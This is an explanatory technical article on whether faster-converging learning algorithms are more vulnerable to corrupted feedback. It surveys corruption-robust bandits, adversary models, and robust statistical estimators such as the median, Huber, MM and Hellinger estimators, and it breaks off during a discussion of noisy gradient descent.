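# Are faster-converging learning algorithms necessarily more vulnerable to corrupted feedback?

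## What faster learning and corrupted feedback mean

A learning algorithm turns observations into an estimate or a choice, and revises it as more observations come in. Some algorithms need only a few observations to get close to the right answer, while others need many. Researchers in several fields have proved theorems in which faster learners are easier to mislead with false feedback. A recent and very general version comes from Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*. They studied agents who learn to play a game against one another and see only their own payoffs, and concluded that the faster an algorithm converges, the more vulnerable it is to an attacker who alters the payoffs an agent sees.

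Corrupted feedback is any observation that differs from what the true process would have produced, whether by error or by design. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) makes no assumption about the cause and allows for outliers, mislabelled data and malicious interference. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) is motivated by commercial cases, such as bots that trigger a rival's advertisement and never click on it, or competitors who post fake restaurant reviews.

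"Faster" and "more vulnerable" each have several meanings in this literature, and a trade-off that holds under one pair of meanings may not hold under another.

### Speed

The convergence rate is how fast a learner's error shrinks with the number of observations or steps when the feedback is clean. Usually the error after t steps is at most a constant times t^(−α), and a larger α means a faster algorithm. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many steps when α = 1/2 and 10,000 times as many when α = 1/4.

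Statisticians who work with a fixed sample tend to compare estimators by statistical efficiency, which is the lowest achievable variance divided by the estimator's own variance when the assumed model is true. An estimator with efficiency 0.5 typically needs twice as much data to match the best one. Both may still have the same exponent α, in which case greater efficiency improves only the constant, and this speeds up learning much less than a change of exponent would.

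A learner that has to act while it learns also loses reward through its mistakes. Regret is the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always taking the best action, and clean regret is an algorithm's regret on uncorrupted feedback. If the best action beats the next one by a gap Δ in average reward, good algorithms achieve clean regret of order log T / Δ. Bounds that don't depend on the gap are usually of order √T. For a million rounds and a gap of 0.1, these come to about 138 and 1,000, ignoring constants, while always taking the worse action would give a regret of 100,000. The first two are sublinear, meaning that the loss per round goes to zero as T grows. The last is linear, so the loss per round stays constant.

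Some authors use the average rewards of the actions in this sum, and others use the rewards that actually occurred. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, note that the version with averages (pseudo-regret) is the weaker guarantee. Lykouris and colleagues count the altered rewards, while Wang and colleagues count the true ones, which seems better for something like spam. The two counts differ by no more than the total corruption.

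### Harm

The most direct measure of harm is displacement, the distance that corruption moves an estimate. Take a learner that averages n observations, each made up of the true mean, some random noise and a corruption cᵢ. The average then equals

true mean + average noise + (c₁ + … + cₙ)/n.

If corruption changes the observations by at most C in total absolute size, it shifts the average of n observations by at most C/n. For example, a total change of 10 across 100 observations shifts the average by at most 0.1. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) similarly splits the error of a regression estimate into a noise term and a corruption term. In a game, the corresponding measure is the distance from the true equilibrium to the point where the players eventually settle.

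The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For the average of 100 numbers it is 1/100, since changing a single number can move the average by any amount. This measure applies only when the data are unbounded. Where rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they do in most work on sequential choice, corruption cannot push an average reward above 1, but it can still lead the algorithm to make worse choices.

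That is why those papers state harm as regret in terms of the corruption budget C, the total size of the changes made to the feedback over the run. Wang and colleagues prove a typical guarantee for K actions, T rounds and a budget the learner knows: regret of order √(KT) + KC, up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the regret under clean feedback, and the second is the regret added by corruption. An algorithm's tolerance is the largest budget under which it still reaches the right answer or keeps sublinear regret.

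### Bandit feedback and full feedback

How long corrupted feedback harms a learner depends on what the learner sees. Suppose a platform recommends one of two restaurants each evening. Guests' ratings average 0.6 for restaurant A and 0.5 for restaurant B. A competitor lowers the first ten ratings of A by 0.2 each, which uses a budget of 2.

Under full feedback, the platform learns every evening how both restaurants would have done. From the tenth evening on, ignoring chance variation, A's recorded average after n evenings is 0.6 − 2/n. This average overtakes B's after the twentieth evening, and the false ratings hardly matter from then on.

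Under bandit feedback, the platform sees only the rating of the restaurant it recommends. (Papers often call the actions "arms", after slot machines.) Suppose the platform tries each restaurant ten times and then always recommends the one with the better average. A averages 0.4 and B averages 0.5, so the platform sticks with B. It gets no new ratings of A to dilute the ten false ones, and it loses 0.1 every evening from then on. A corruption budget of 2 is therefore enough to cause linear regret. This learner is crude, and a better one would occasionally try A again.

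Other problems give the learner richer feedback. Zhang and Cutkosky's learner receives a gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest from its current position and how steeply it rises. Corruption alters this gradient.

### Noise, a corrupted share, a budget

Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, put noise and corruption side by side in one line. The learner observes

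yₜ = true reward + ξₜ + cₜ,

where the noise ξₜ averages zero and the adversary picks the corruption cₜ, subject to |c₁| + … + |c_T| ≤ C. Noise has no aim. Its effect on an average of n observations shrinks like 1/√n without anyone having to defend against it.

Random noise also creates a trade-off between aggressive learning and robustness. *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) analyzes how noisy payoffs affect the choice of learning rate, which sets how far one observation moves the learner's current estimate. A learner that observes payoffs perfectly can keep this rate constant. With noisy payoffs, one term of the regret bound grows linearly unless the rate shrinks over time. This result covers random errors and doesn't establish what happens when an opponent chooses which observations to corrupt.

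Corruption can also be limited to a share of the rounds instead of a fixed total. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) mentions earlier work in which, up to any point in the run, at most a fixed fraction of the rounds is corrupt. If that fraction is 1% and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the adversary can keep an average off by as much as 0.01 indefinitely, because the number of corrupted rounds grows with the data. With a fixed budget C, the error in an average of n rewards shrinks as C/n. The two assumptions can be compared by converting a budget to a share. An algorithm that tolerates a budget of √T over a million rounds tolerates a total change of 1,000, which is enough to falsify completely only one round in a thousand, and that share falls further as T grows.

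A few authors count corrupted rounds and ignore the size of the changes. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) does so for a learner that infers someone's preferences from their choices, where C is the number of rounds in which the observed choice was not the best one. If each round's change is at most 1, the total size of the changes never exceeds the count, but the count can be much larger than the total size. For example, a million changes of 0.001 each add up to only 1,000.

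### The adversary's view and the learner's knowledge

An adversary may corrupt the feedback after seeing the learner's action, or may have to fix the corruption for every action before the learner randomly draws one. Lykouris and colleagues assume the second kind of adversary, who knows the probability the learner gives each action but not which one it will draw.

An attacker who sees the learner's choice before acting may need much less corruption than one who must commit first. Suppose the platform recommends restaurant A at random on one evening in a hundred, and the competitor wants every rating of A to come out 0.2 too low for 10,000 evenings. If he can wait to see the recommendation, he acts on about 100 evenings, and his changes to the ratings total about 20. If he has to commit first, he must plan a false rating for every evening, and the planned changes total 2,000. Wang and colleagues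 make the same comparison in general terms for an attack that makes the best action look bad each time the learner tries it. The total corruption may be only on the order of log T, or some other sublinear amount, if the adversary sees the action first, but it is on the order of T if he commits first.

*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that distinguishing an adversary who sees the learner's action from one who commits first is equivalent to measuring corruption in two different ways. One measure adds up the corruption of the chosen actions only. The other adds up the largest corruption planned for any action in each round, so it is never smaller. The paper also proves that only randomness gives the learner an advantage when the adversary commits first. If the algorithm is deterministic, that adversary can work out the next action in advance and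 is as dangerous as one who sees it.

Papers name these adversaries differently. Di and Gu, like Liu and colleagues, call the adversary who sees the action "strong" and the one who commits first "weak". Wang and colleagues call the one who commits first "medium" and use "weak" for an adversary who does not react to the learner at all.

It also matters whether the learner knows C. If it does, it can widen its margin of error for an action it has tried n times, from about √(log T / n) to √(log T / n) + C/n, and rule out the action only when the evidence exceeds the wider margin. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that an upper bound on C also suffices. Lykouris and colleagues observe that the simple version of this defence adds regret that grows with C even when nobody corrupts the feedback.

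When the algorithm doesn't know C, the achievable regret again depends on the adversary. Against one who commits first, Liu and colleagues describe a general way to convert an algorithm that needs to know C into one that doesn't, which multiplies the regret by only about log T. For an adversary who sees the action, *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) gives one algorithm that knows C and another that does not. Both have near-optimal regret without corruption, but the extra regret from corruption grows like C in the first and like C² in the second, and the paper's lower bounds leave little room for improvement. Over a million rounds with C = 1,000, the extra regret is on the order of a thousand for the first algorithm and a million for the second, which could wipe out the entire reward. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust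 Contextual Pricing* (2026) proves that even in a simple pricing problem, no algorithm without knowledge of C can keep regret to the order of C + log T with probability 1 − 1/T.

### Three readings of "necessarily"

The claim that faster learners are necessarily more fragile can mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence.

(a) The claim may mean that raising one algorithm's speed setting lowers its tolerance for corrupted feedback. The setting might be the learning rate, which Yao and colleagues vary in two algorithms for games. To establish this reading for an algorithm, one holds the problem and the adversary fixed, changes only the setting, and shows that a smaller corruption budget does the same damage at faster settings. A guarantee that gets worse with speed is not enough, because it may only reflect a weak proof, so one also needs an attack that works. A range of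 settings over which speed rises and tolerance stays the same would refute the reading for that algorithm. Even a solid result would leave open whether a different design could avoid the problem. *No-Regret Learning in Games with Noisy Feedback* (2022) ends with the same question about a related trade-off, namely whether the one between fast convergence in games and robustness against arbitrary opponents is inherent in the problem or an artefact of the algorithm.

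(b) Any algorithm with a given clean rate can tolerate only a limited amount of corruption, and that limit falls as the rate improves. Establishing this takes an impossibility theorem that covers all such algorithms, because tests of particular ones can't rule out exceptions. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) has a theorem of the right form for one search problem: if an algorithm that doesn't know the corruption budget C has clean regret R(T), then some corruption of total size 2R(T) forces it into linear regret. Refuting such a limit would take an algorithm with the same clean regret that withstands more corruption from the same adversary, with the same knowledge of C. An algorithm that needs to know C therefore wouldn't refute this theorem.

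A slow algorithm may also tolerate far less corruption than its upper limit. He and colleagues say it is possible for an algorithm with clean regret of order T^0.75 to keep sublinear regret at corruption levels where near-optimal algorithms do not. They do not claim that slow convergence itself provides protection.

(c) Of any two algorithms, the faster is the more fragile. One counterexample would refute this, provided that both algorithms face the same problem and the same adversary, with the same information about the budget and the same measure of speed. Proving it would require a theorem about every pair. A counterexample with a deliberately bad slow algorithm would technically refute the claim but teach little, so both algorithms should be serious candidates. Two equally fast algorithms with very different tolerance would not strictly contradict (c), but they would show that something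 other than speed strongly affects tolerance.

Reading (c) is the strongest. It would imply (a), because two settings of one algorithm are two algorithms. A ceiling of the kind in (b) implies neither (a) nor (c), because it doesn't restrict what happens below it.

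## Estimating from a fixed sample: efficiency and robustness in statistics

The oldest version of the trade-off comes from statistics, where the task is to estimate a single number from data already collected, some of it false. The learner has no actions to choose, so the trade-off depends on how much weight the estimator gives each value. False values are common even when nobody deliberately corrupts the data. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reviewed reports on industrial, medical and seismological data and concluded that 5–10% wrong values seem to be the rule.

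### How far one value moves an estimate

Let T(F) be the value an estimator settles on when it has unlimited data from a distribution F. Now mix in a small share t of false data, all at one point x, and write δₓ for a distribution that sits entirely at x. The influence function is the change in the estimate per unit of false data, as the share shrinks to nothing:

IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)] / t.

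One false value x among n values makes up 1/n of the sample, so it moves the estimate by roughly IF(x)/n. Statisticians call the largest absolute value of IF(x) over all x the gross-error sensitivity.

For the mean, the mixture has mean (1 − t)μ + tx, so IF(x) = x − μ, which has no upper limit. If 100 measurements lie around 50 and a slipped decimal point turns one of them into 5,000, the mean rises by about 49.5. For the median, the influence has size 1/(2f), where f is the density of the data at the median, and its direction depends only on which side of the median the false value falls. For normal data with standard deviation σ, this size is 1.25σ, so one false value among 100 moves the median by about 0.0125σ, whether that value is slightly too high or a hundred times too high.

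The influence function also determines how many values an estimator needs to reach a given precision. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) shows that the variance of an estimate from n clean values is approximately the average of IF(x)², divided by n. For the mean of normal data, that average is σ², the lowest possible, so the mean has an efficiency of 100%. For the median, it is (π/2)σ², or about 1.57σ², so the efficiency is 2/π, or about 64%.

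Two compromises do much better than the median on clean data. The Hodges–Lehmann estimator averages every pair of values and takes the median of those averages. Huber's estimator T solves

ψ((x₁ − T)/σ) + … + ψ((xₙ − T)/σ) = 0,

where ψ(u) = u as long as u lies between −k and k, and ψ stays at −k or k outside that range. A value within k standard deviations counts as it would in the mean, and one further out counts as if it were k standard deviations away. Estimators defined by an equation of this form are M-estimators. The mean has no cap, and the median is the limit as k goes to zero.

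| Estimator | Efficiency, normal data | Breakdown point, large samples | Gross-error sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | 0% | unlimited |
| Median | 64% | 50% | 1.25σ |
| Hodges–Lehmann | 95.5% | 29% | 1.77σ |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 95% | 50% | 1.64σ |

The breakdown points follow from counting. If a share ε of the values is false, a pair contains no false value with probability (1 − ε)², so clean pairs are in the majority until ε reaches 1 − 1/√2, about 29.3%. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) gives exact formulas for three versions of the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, and the one that uses all ordered pairs withstands 29 false values among 100. In Huber's estimator, each false value's pull on the estimate is at most k. If the estimate drifts far from the good values, each of them pulls it back by k, so false values can move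 it arbitrarily far only when they make up at least half the sample. This assumes that σ is known or that the analyst estimates it robustly too.

All four estimators have errors that shrink like 1/√n, so their differences in efficiency affect only the constant factor. On clean data, the median needs 1.57 times as many values as the mean to be equally accurate, whether the mean is taken over 100 values or a million. Huber's estimator needs about 5% more data than the mean.

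The mean can also easily lose its efficiency advantage over the median. Hampel recounts a calculation by the statistician John Tukey in which up to 10% of the data come from a normal distribution with three times the usual spread. At 10%, the mean's efficiency falls to about 70%, roughly the same as the median's. A mean that excludes the top and bottom 6% of the data stays above 95% efficiency at every contamination level up to 10%.

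### Hampel's trade-off

If robustness is measured by influence, some efficiency must be sacrificed to get it. For normal data, a fully efficient estimator of the mean μ must give each observation x an influence of exactly x − μ, which grows without limit. Any cap on the influence therefore raises the variance.

Among M-estimators that are correct on clean data and whose gross-error sensitivity stays below a chosen bound, Hampel found the one with the least variance. It uses the score, which is the derivative of the log-density with respect to the unknown parameter, shifted if necessary and then cut off at a fixed height on both sides. For a normal mean this is Huber's estimator, with one value of k for each bound. *Optimal robust estimators for families of distributions on the integers* (2019) notes that the reverse problem, minimising sensitivity under a limit on variance, has a solution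 of the same form.

Efficiency and robustness trade off both when tuning one estimator and as a limit on a whole class. No M-estimator with 95% efficiency for normal data has a gross-error sensitivity below 1.64σ, and Loh's slides include a theorem that no M-estimator in a very broad class gets below the median's 1.25σ. But most of the efficiency the median lacks can be gained with a fairly small increase in sensitivity. Moving from the median to k = 1 raises the efficiency from 64% to 90% and the sensitivity only from 1.25σ to 1.46σ. At k = 2 the figures are 99% and 2.10σ, and gaining the last 1% of efficiency makes the sensitivity unlimited.

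The median is the slower estimator, but it can be the better one when the share of false values doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If 10% of the values are false and all of them are very high, the median shifts by 0.14σ, while Huber's estimator with k = 1.345 shifts by about 0.18σ. Loh shows that the median's worst-case bias is the smallest possible for any estimator that shifts by c when c is added to every value. More data reduce the random error but not these shifts, so beyond a few dozen observations the median is more accurate than Huber's estimator in this worst case.

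Huber originally studied a different problem. *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) recounts that in 1964 he considered errors that are roughly normal apart from a limited share of gross errors, and asked which estimator has the smallest variance under the worst possible contamination. The capped estimator is also the best by this measure. Huber assumed that the errors are symmetric, so false values could add spread but not push the estimate in one direction. This seems reasonable for accidental errors but not for errors chosen by an adversary.

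The breakdown point, however, is 50% for every finite k, so by this measure there is no trade-off unless the cap is removed completely.

Some measures even reverse the ranking. Loh defines local-shift sensitivity as the largest change in a value's influence per unit that the value moves. It is 1 for the mean but infinite for the median, because a value that moves just across the centre switches from pulling the estimate down to pulling it up. *Optimal tradeoffs between variance and sensitivity, via Hellinger-Kantorovich geometry* (2026) uses its own measure of sensitivity and finds the same order. For Huber's estimator, the sensitivity approaches 1 as the cap grows, and increases without bound as the cap shrinks and the estimator approaches the median. An adversary who can shift many values slightly therefore poses a different threat from one who can replace a few.

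### Tuning breakdown and efficiency separately

In regression, which fits a line or plane to data, capping the influence of large residuals is not enough to make the fit robust. A point with an extreme x-value (a leverage point) can pull the line so close to itself that its residual is too small for the cap to apply. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, points out that Huber's M-estimator for regression therefore has a breakdown point of 0%, the same as ordinary least squares.

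S-estimators avoid the problem. They choose the line whose residuals have the smallest spread, using a measure of spread that outliers can't inflate, and they can reach a 50% breakdown point. But a single tuning constant sets both their breakdown point and their efficiency, as *On the maximum bias functions of MM-estimates and constrained M-estimates of regression* (2007) explains, so raising the efficiency lowers the breakdown point. In simulations with normal errors in *A Class of Robust and Fully Efficient Regression Estimators* (Gervini and Yohai, 2002), an S-estimator with a 50% breakdown point had an efficiency of about 27%.

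Yohai (1987), in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, separated the two settings with what he called MM-estimates. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit a line with a high breakdown point, however inefficient.
2. Use its residuals to compute a robust estimate of the spread of the errors, and hold this fixed.
3. Starting from the robust line, compute an M-estimate that gives less weight to large residuals and none at all to very large ones.

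Outliers cannot inflate the spread from step 2, so step 3 can use nearly all of the good data. According to *Robust Linear Regression* (2014), the breakdown point depends only on the constant in the robust steps, and the efficiency depends only on the constant in step 3. An analyst can therefore have 50% breakdown and 95% efficiency together. Within this family, raising the speed setting does not change the breakdown point, which contradicts reading (a) if tolerance means the breakdown point.

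Raising efficiency can still increase the error caused by false data, because an estimate can be badly wrong long before it breaks down. With a common choice of weights, an efficiency of 85% means ignoring points more than 3.44 standard deviations from the line, and 95% means ignoring only those beyond about 4.7, so a false point four standard deviations out still affects the estimate at 95%. *Robust and sparse estimators for linear regression models* (2015) reports a recommendation to stop at 85%, because with normal errors and normal x-values the largest possible bias at that level is still the same as for the initial S-estimator. Gervini and Yohai add that MM-estimators with a positive breakdown point can come close to full efficiency but never reach it.

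### Full efficiency with another kind of robustness

Full efficiency is possible if one gives up bounded influence and asks for robustness in a different sense. Beran (1977), in *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimates for Parametric Models*, proposed to estimate the density of the data without assuming a model, for instance with a smoothed histogram, and then to pick the member of the assumed family that lies closest to it. Closeness here means Hellinger distance. For two densities p and q its square is

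∫ (√p − √q)² = 2 − 2 ∫ √(pq),

so the smallest distance goes with the largest overlap ∫ √(pq).

When the model is true, Beran's estimator is as efficient as maximum likelihood. *Approximate Information Tests on Statistical Submanifolds* (2019) gives expansions of both estimators, which differ only by terms that vanish faster than 1/√n. The two estimators therefore have the same influence function. For a normal mean, that function is x − μ, which is unbounded, so by Hampel's standard Beran's estimator is no more robust than the sample mean.

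But the Hellinger estimate responds very differently from the mean to bad data. Suppose 10% of the values sit 1,000 standard deviations above the rest. The mean moves up by 100 standard deviations. A normal curve centred on the good data has an overlap of about √0.9 = 0.95 with the observed density, while one centred on the false data has an overlap of at most √0.1 = 0.32, so the Hellinger estimate stays with the good data. It would move to a distant cluster only if that cluster made up about half the sample.

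The discrepancy comes from the order of the limits. The influence function fixes the false value x and lets the share of false values shrink to zero. If the share instead stays at 10% and x moves further and further away, the effect on the Hellinger estimate eventually fades. Some authors therefore plot the effect for a fixed share, which they call the α-influence curve. *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimators for Complex Survey Designs* (2025) uses both curves for a version of the estimator for survey data, and reports full efficiency when the model holds and high robustness, even to leverage points.

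Lindsay (1994), in *Efficiency Versus Robustness*, concluded that the influence curve is a poor measure of robustness for this whole type of estimator, and put another function in its place. Let δ be the relative excess of a value in the data: the observed frequency minus the frequency under the model, divided by the frequency under the model. The residual adjustment function A(δ) determines how strongly that excess counts. *A Novel Minimum Divergence Approach to Robust Speaker Identification* (2015) gives the conditions A(0) = 0 and A′(0) = 1, and notes that maximum likelihood has A(δ) = δ. For Hellinger distance it is

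A(δ) = 2(√(1 + δ) − 1).

If a value should turn up in 0.1% of cases but turns up in 5%, its δ is 49. Maximum likelihood counts this excess as 49, and the Hellinger estimator counts it as about 12. The two functions have the same slope near δ = 0, where all the residuals lie when the model is right and the sample is large, so the Hellinger estimator loses no efficiency on clean data to first order. Lindsay also showed that how A behaves for large δ determines breakdown, and described estimators with full first-order efficiency and a 50% breakdown point.

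The trade-off remains in the second-order terms, which become negligible as the sample grows. According to *Estimation and tests for models satisfying linear constraints with unknown parameter* (2008), an estimator loses more second-order efficiency the more A curves at zero. The curvature is 0 for maximum likelihood and −1/2 for Hellinger distance. The same paper cites a result that no estimator in a standard family of such estimators beats the Hellinger estimator on both second-order efficiency and robustness.

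Related estimators show a first-order trade-off for some models but not others. *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2026) compares the optimal variance at different breakdown points. For the mean of a normal distribution, the setting that raises the breakdown point does not affect the variance. In every other case the paper tabulates, a higher breakdown point means a higher variance.

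Beran (1977), in *Robust Location Estimates*, says that efficiency and robustness "prove compatible", but robustness there means stability under small changes in Hellinger distance. How much the result proves therefore depends on which deviations matter. Rounding, for example, is not a small change by this measure, because it turns a continuous distribution into a set of spikes. *Efficient Robust Estimates in Parametric Models* acknowledges this as a possible objection.

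Neighbourhoods of this kind can be very small. Beran's *Asymptotic Lower Bounds for Risk in Robust Estimation* uses a radius of order 1/√n. Replacing a share ε of the distribution with far-off values moves it a squared Hellinger distance of about ε, so a radius of c/√n allows only about c² such values, however large the sample. Lindsay's 50% breakdown result is the more relevant guarantee against a fixed share of false data.

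### When the rate itself is at stake

In all these cases the robust estimator loses at most a constant factor on clean data. In other problems the fast estimator's convergence rate has a better exponent, so its advantage on clean data grows with the sample size.

Suppose a bus comes every θ minutes and passengers arrive at random, so their waits are spread evenly between 0 and θ. We want to estimate θ from 1,000 recorded waits. A natural estimate is the longest wait, which on average falls short by θ/1,001, or 0.1%. If θ is 20 minutes, that is about a second. Another estimate is twice the median wait, which has a typical error of θ/√1,000, about 3%, or 38 seconds. The error shrinks like 1/n for the longest wait but like 1/√n for the doubled median, so the doubled median would need a million waits to be as accurate as the longest of a thousand.

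The maximum converges so quickly because the distribution has a sharp edge, and the largest observation falls close to it. But the estimate depends only on that observation. If a clerk enters a single wait of 200 minutes, the estimate becomes 200 minutes, while the doubled median moves by about two seconds. Even without such errors, rounding can remove the maximum's advantage. Hampel mentions that rounding alone invalidates the theory behind such "superefficient" estimators, and waits rounded to the nearest minute can't locate θ to within a second.

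A simple fix is to drop the top m values and use the largest one left. If at most m waits are falsely high, this estimate never exceeds θ. On clean data it falls short by an average of (m + 1)/(n + 1) of θ. Dropping ten of 1,000 values makes the estimate 1.1%, or 13 seconds, too low on average. That error is about ten times the maximum's and about a third of the doubled median's. An analyst can scale the estimate up to remove the average shortfall, which leaves a random error of about 0.3% on clean data. With ten false values, the error can still reach about 1%.

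No other method could do much better against m false values. If the true interval were 20.2 minutes, about ten of the 1,000 waits would exceed 20. Someone could replace those ten with waits drawn evenly from 0 to 20, and the data would look exactly like uncorrupted data from a 20-minute service. Any estimator would treat the two cases the same way, so its estimate must be off by at least 0.1 minutes, or 0.5%, in one of them. In general, m changes can force an error of order m/n. This limit also applies to slow estimators, so it does not by itself make fast ones more fragile.

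However, the convergence rate depends on m, the number of values dropped. If m stays fixed as the sample grows, the error still shrinks like 1/n, and protection increases it only by a constant factor. If m grows like √n, the error shrinks like 1/√n, the same as for the doubled median. With 1,000 waits, the two errors are roughly equal at m = 31. If m is a fixed share of the data, the unscaled estimate stops converging to the true value. Tolerating corrupted values therefore reduces the exponent of the convergence rate only when the number tolerated has to grow with the sample. The analyst also has to choose m in advance, and dropping values increases the error even if every value is genuine. Similarly, a bandit algorithm that widens its margins for a corruption budget performs worse even when no feedback is corrupted.

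### A slow regression and its repair

Least median of squares, a regression method that Rousseeuw developed from an idea of Hampel's, converges at a slower rate than competing methods as the sample grows. Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of the squared residuals. Rousseeuw replaced the sum with the median. With a single x-variable, this amounts to finding the narrowest strip that covers half the points.

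Least median of squares has a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible. In one test, Rousseeuw generated 30 good points around the line y = x + 2 and added a cluster of 20 bad ones. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47. Three robust methods then in use, including Huber's, gave almost the same line. Least median of squares gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09, close to the true values of 1 and 2.

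But its error shrinks only like n^(−1/3), while that of least squares shrinks like n^(−1/2), so its efficiency relative to least squares tends to zero as n grows. In Gervini and Yohai's simulations with two coefficients, this efficiency was 20% with 20 observations and 8% with 1,000.

Rousseeuw was not very troubled by this, since he saw the method mainly as a way to find outliers, and he proposed following it with a second stage. One option is a single step of an M-estimator starting from the robust line. Like a step of Newton's method, this roughly squares the initial error. With 1,000 observations, an error of order 0.1 becomes one of order 0.01, which is below the ordinary random error of about 0.03, so the estimate regains the usual 1/√n rate. According to Rousseeuw, this approach can reach an efficiency of more than 95%. *The Symmetric Location Problem* (2026) uses a similar method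 to estimate a single location, starting from the sample median and taking one Newton-like step to gain efficiency.

The other option is to discard every point with a large residual, say more than 2.5 standard deviations, and run least squares on the rest. Gervini and Yohai cite a proof by He and Portnoy that the resulting estimate still converges at the slow rate, because a fixed fraction of the initial error carries over. For normal errors and a cutoff of 2.5, the fraction is about 9% by their formula. This matters little in practice, because if the initial error is about n^(−1/3), the carried-over error exceeds ordinary random error only beyond about two million observations.

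Gervini and Yohai removed the remaining efficiency loss by computing the cutoff from the data. They compare the number of large residuals with the number expected under a normal distribution, and discard only the excess. Among 1,000 points, about 12 should lie beyond 2.5 standard deviations. If 62 do, the method drops roughly the 50 with the largest residuals. On clean data, the excess tends to zero as the sample grows, the cutoff tends to infinity, and the method becomes ordinary least squares, with its full efficiency and 1/√n rate. The breakdown point stays at 50% in large samples.

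In the simulations with two coefficients and 1,000 clean observations, efficiency was 8% for least median of squares, 79% with the fixed cutoff and 93% with the adaptive one. Gervini and Yohai also computed the largest bias that false data at a single point can cause. With 10% false data, it was 0.83 for least median of squares and 0.85 for the adaptive method, in units of the error spread. When they replaced 3 to 10 of 50 observations with outliers in the worst position tested, the adaptive method had the smaller mean squared error every time. With five outliers near the bulk of the x-values, its error was 0.16, compared with 0.48 for least median of squares.

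This is very nearly a counterexample to reading (c). The faster method has the same breakdown point as the slower one in large samples, an almost identical worst-case bias and a lower total error on corrupted data, and statisticians do use the slower method. The gain requires a reasonable amount of data. With 20 clean observations and five coefficients, the adaptive method's efficiency was only 26%, against 18% for least median of squares. The adaptive method's influence function is unbounded, like that of least squares. Gervini and Yohai conclude from this, as Lindsay did from the Hellinger estimator, that bounded influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

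## Step size and momentum: how update rules pass on errors

Many learning algorithms keep a current estimate and revise it after each observation, without ever holding the whole sample at once. The damage from a false observation therefore depends on when it arrives and how far the estimate moves in response.

The simplest rule of this kind moves the estimate x a fixed fraction h of the way to each new observation y:

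new x = x + h(y − x).

Here h is the learning rate. Suppose one observation is too high by M. The estimate rises by hM at once. Every later step keeps a share 1 − h of the old estimate, so after k further steps the estimate is still too high by h(1 − h)^k M. Summed over all steps, these displacements come to

hM [1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …] = M,

whatever the value of h.

The false value moves the faster learner's estimate (h = 0.5) by 0.5M, and the effect falls below 0.01M after 6 further steps. It moves the slower learner's estimate (h = 0.05) by only 0.05M, but the effect takes 32 further steps to fall below 0.01M.

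Which learner is easier to mislead depends on the adversary's goal. If only the final estimate matters, he can use his whole budget on the last observation. To shift the estimate by D, he must shift that observation by D/h, which is 2D for h = 0.5 and 20D for h = 0.05. Reading (a) therefore holds here, and tolerance is inversely proportional to the learning rate. If he instead wants to keep the estimate too high by D for 1,000 steps, he must raise the first observation by D/h and each later one by D to hold the estimate in place. The total corruption is 1,001D for the fast learner and 1,019D for the slow one, a difference of less than 2%.

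A constant bias also eventually affects both step sizes equally. If every observation is too high by b, the estimate is too high by b[1 − (1 − h)^k] after k steps. After ten steps, this error is 0.999b for h = 0.5 and 0.40b for h = 0.05, and both approach b as k grows.

A lower learning rate h permanently reduces the effect of random noise but only delays the effect of bias. If the observations have standard deviation σ, the estimate fluctuates with variance σ²h/(2 − h). Its standard deviation is 0.58σ for h = 0.5 and 0.16σ for h = 0.05, however long the learner runs.

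### Gradient descent with noisy gradients

Gradient descent applies the same idea to any smooth function f that a learner wants to minimise. At each step it moves against the gradient g:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αgₜ.

The smoothing rule is the special case with f(x) = (x − μ)²/2 and α = h, where μ is the true mean. Each observation y gives a noisy gradient x − y in place of the true gradient x − μ.

With several variables, f usually curves more in some directions than in others. The condition number κ = L/m is the ratio of the largest curvature, L, to the smallest, m. The step size α has to stay below 2/L, or the estimate overshoots further and further in the most curved direction, and a step this small makes slow progress in the least curved one. For κ = 100, gradient descent can at best multiply the error by 0.980 per step, so a tenfold reduction takes about 115 steps.

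Momentum speeds this up by carrying over part of the previous move. Polyak's heavy-ball method uses

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αgₜ + β(xₜ − xₜ₋₁).

Momentum builds up moves that keep pointing the same way and partly cancels moves that alternate in direction. On quadratic functions with condition number κ = 100, the best step size and momentum eventually multiply the error by 0.818 per step, which reduces it tenfold in about 11 steps. Nesterov's accelerated method adds momentum in the same way, but computes the gradient at the point the estimate would reach by momentum alone.

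Van Scoy and Lessard (2021), in *The Speed–Robustness Trade-Off for First-Order Methods with Additive Gradient Noise*, measured how much this speed increases sensitivity to noise when each gradient contains independent random noise with mean zero. At first, the error is large compared with the noise and shrinks by a factor ρ at each step, so a smaller ρ means a faster method. Later, the error levels off, and the root-mean-square distance from the minimum stays near some value γ, which is smaller for methods that are less sensitive to noise. Both ρ and γ are worst-case values over a given class of functions.

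For gradient descent with step size α = (1 − ρ)/m, noise of standard deviation σ and a single variable,

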